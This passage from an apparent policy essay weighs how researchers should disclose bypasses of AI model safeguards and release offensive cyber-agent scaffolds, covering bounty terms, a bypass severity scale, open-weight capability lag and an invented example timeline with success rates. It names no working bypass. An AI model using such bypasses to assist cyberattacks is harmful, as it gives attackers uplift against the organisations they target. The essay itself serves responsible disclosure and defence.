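Anthropic promised in its May 2026 bug bounty policy to acknowledge reports within three business days. It set no deadline for a fix and asked researchers to publish nothing about a vulnerability until they had written confirmation from the company. Researchers could report similar flaws to other companies. The programme excluded bypasses and directed them to a separate email address, so it is unclear whether the three-day promise applied to them. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber bypasses of that model.

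Anthropic's own bounty policy lets the company decide when a researcher may publish, an awkward contrast with the 30-day limit it will soon set for software vendors. A researcher who publishes without confirmation might also lose the policy's promise of no legal action, which covers people who follow its rules.

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty programme for safety problems. The programme excluded bypasses, apart from occasional private campaigns on particular harms, and OpenAI announced no response time or publication date. It accepts reports of ways to evade account bans, and may reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have "discrete remediation steps". This is a reasonable way to run a bounty, since a company can check whether it has completed a discrete fix, but it disadvantages bypasses with no simple fix, some of which may be the most serious.

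Anthropic has drafted a scale that could help set priorities. It rates a cyber bypass from 0 to 4, based on how much the bypass adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily attackers can find it. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0. Anthropic's example is a bypass that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021. The bypass would have been serious before anyone knew of the flaw, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

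The rating can fall even if the provider does nothing, because attackers get better tools elsewhere. Anthropic can also raise the rating when it sees no prospect of a fix. That makes sense as a measure of danger, but it means a deadline can't produce a fix for some of the highest-rated bypasses.

For academic papers, 30 days is a reasonable default. The provider doesn't have to wait for customers to install anything, and it can often adjust a classifier before it retrains the model. After 30 days, the authors can disclose that they used a bypass, how often it worked and how the provider responded. They should leave out the bypass itself, whether or not the provider has fixed it. Schneier argued that vendors could dismiss a flaw if researchers withheld the details, but here the conference's reviewers could check the claim privately.

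### How long a provider's fix can hold attackers back

An attacker who loses access to a hosted model can switch to an open-weight one, so the fix protects people only to the extent that the open-weight model is worse at carrying out the attack.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed hosted ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made the same comparison. On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it used few networks.

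The gap may no longer be shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October, based on GLM-5.3. In May, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months in general capability, so open-weight models may be further behind in hacking than in other work.

A single number also hides large differences between tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI just before the planned release of its weights in July. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 exploit-writing tests, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards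 didn't prevent it from attempting any of these tasks.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 could solve some long attack tasks that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025, but the best hosted models were still more reliable.

The lag limits what a fix can achieve. Suppose an open-weight model matches a hosted one L months after the hosted model's release. Researchers report a bypass m months after that release, and the provider takes f months to fix it. The fix then keeps that level of capability from attackers for at most

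L − m − f months.

Suppose the lag is six months, researchers report the problem after two months, and the fix takes another month. The fix then helps for three months. If the lag is four months, it helps for only one, and researchers who wait 100 days for a conference's decision before telling the provider could lose that month entirely.

Reporting a bypass can still help when open-weight models soon catch up with the hosted model. The bypass may also work on the provider's next model, which will again be ahead of anything attackers can download. Fixing it early protects that model too, so the benefit can last long after open-weight models have matched the old one. Hosted models may also still be more convenient for attackers who lack the hardware to run a large model.

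### Stronger, but less needed

The scaffold has no owner to wait for, so its authors have to consider what waiting would achieve. An old scaffold becomes more dangerous when models improve, as cochise did. But a better model may also work well with a basic scaffold that anyone can get, which would make the authors' version less useful to attackers.

When models are weak, the new scaffold and the baseline may both fail, leaving little difference between them. The difference can grow as models become good enough to benefit from the new scaffold, then shrink once they can do without it. The timing is uncertain because nobody seems to have tested one scaffold and one baseline across several generations of models. The difference can also shrink simply because the test has become too easy.

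In a hypothetical case, a team's agent works with one hosted and one open-weight model, and needs a bypass only for the hosted one. The agent also finds a flaw in a real backup program. The dates and results are invented, but the six-month lag fits the 2026 measurements.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The provider releases the hosted model |
| 1 March 2027 | The team reports the flaw to the vendor and the bypass to the provider, giving each 30 days |
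| 20 March 2027 | The provider updates its classifier and the bypass stops working in the team's tests |
| 31 March 2027 | The team publishes the flaw and its paper, without the bypass or the scaffold's code |
| 1 August 2027 | A new open-weight model matches the hosted one |
| 1 February 2028 | A stronger open-weight model comes out |

The provider's fix keeps this level of capability from attackers for 134 days, from 20 March to 1 August. It has no effect on people who run the agent with an open-weight model. To estimate what they would gain from the code, the team tests the best open-weight model available on three dates, using its own scaffold and the best public one:

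| Date of test | Successes with the team's scaffold | Successes with the public scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 5 |
| 1 August 2027 | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 9 |
| 1 February 2028 | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 1 |

A fixed six-month wait would end on 1 September, when the scaffold adds the most. Releasing it in March would not avoid that peak, because people who downloaded it then would still have it in September and could use it with the new model. Release dates should therefore be compared by the total the scaffold adds from release onwards.

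Multiplying each difference by the number of months it lasts gives a rough measure of harm. A release on 1 March adds 5 × 5 for the months until August and 9 × 6 for the months until February, or 79. A release on 1 September adds 9 × 5, or 45. Waiting six months therefore avoids about 43% of the harm up to February 2028, assuming attackers are equally active throughout and harm rises with the success rate. Future harm should be counted because old scaffolds grow stronger, but that growth does not justify publishing sooner.

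Waiting until February 2028 would avoid nearly all of the added harm. But by then the code would also add little for defenders and researchers, who could get almost the same results with the public scaffold. Unless someone uses the delay to prepare, the team would lose most of the benefit of publishing along with the harm.

### A release rule tied to defenders' readiness

Complete readiness is impossible, because some organisation will always have weak passwords. The team needs conditions that particular people can meet and others can check. For this agent, the team could release the code when:

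- the windows for the program flaw and the bypass have ended
- at least two outside groups that protect other organisations, such as security companies, have tested rules that detect the unmodified agent
- administrators have had 60 days to act on the paper's advice about the weaknesses the agent exploits
- the team has repeated its tests with the latest open-weight model in the past month and updated its advice and the detection rules if the agent has gained new abilities

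The team could also release the code before the detection rules are ready if new tests show that it adds little to the best public scaffold. Until then, the team can give approved researchers access so they can check the paper.

In the example, the team sends run logs to two security companies on 1 April. The administrators' 60 days end on 30 May, and the companies have working detection rules by 1 July, when the team repeats its tests and releases the code. By the rough measure above, the four-month delay alone avoids only 20 of the 79 units of harm, so most of the benefit has to come from the detection rules and from administrators who fixed their networks. If the rules fail in testing, the team has a good reason to keep access restricted.

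The team also needs enough runs to show that the scaffold adds little. A difference of one success in 20 could easily be luck. If the true success rates are 95% and 90%, the team would need about 210 runs with each scaffold to be reasonably confident that the difference is below ten percentage points. AISI estimated that a long run on its ranges costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At those prices, 420 runs would cost about $19,000 with GLM-5.2 or $500 with V4-Pro, so the choice of model largely determines whether a small research group can afford the test.

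### The objection that the rule never expires

Critics could object that defenders will never say they are ready. A security company has little reason to finish its rules quickly if the code stays private until it does. CERT's old practice of waiting for vendors had the same weakness. The tests might also have to restart every few months as new models come out, and authors who hope to sell their agent could use the requirement to wait as a respectable excuse for not releasing it.

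Project Zero's new policy suggests a partial answer, because its dates don't depend on whether vendors have finished their fixes. Silvanovich explains that Project Zero often had to contact a vendor several times just to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. Agreeing on whether defenders in general are ready would be even harder.

The release rule therefore needs dates as well as conditions. The team could give the security companies 90 days to test their rules, after which the release would no longer depend on those tests. A new model would require new tests but wouldn't restart the 90 days. The team would also set a final date, perhaps a year after its first reports, and release the code then unless somebody outside the team, such as a member of the conference's ethics committee, finds specific evidence for an extension. Any extension would need its own end date and a public reason.

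These limits resolve the objection for most agents, but not for one that would still add a great deal of serious harm if released on the final date. Repeated extensions could keep such an agent private forever. The outside reviewer should then call the decision a refusal to publish the code rather than a delay. A rule that guaranteed release would be simpler, but it would require publication even if the agent could sabotage a power plant and nobody had found a defence.

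The rule can also expire when someone else publishes a comparable scaffold. The team's code then adds little, and the reason for holding it back largely disappears. The least cautious authors can therefore end the wait for everyone else, which is unfair to teams that followed the rule. Those teams will at least have published their papers on time, since the rule delayed only the code.
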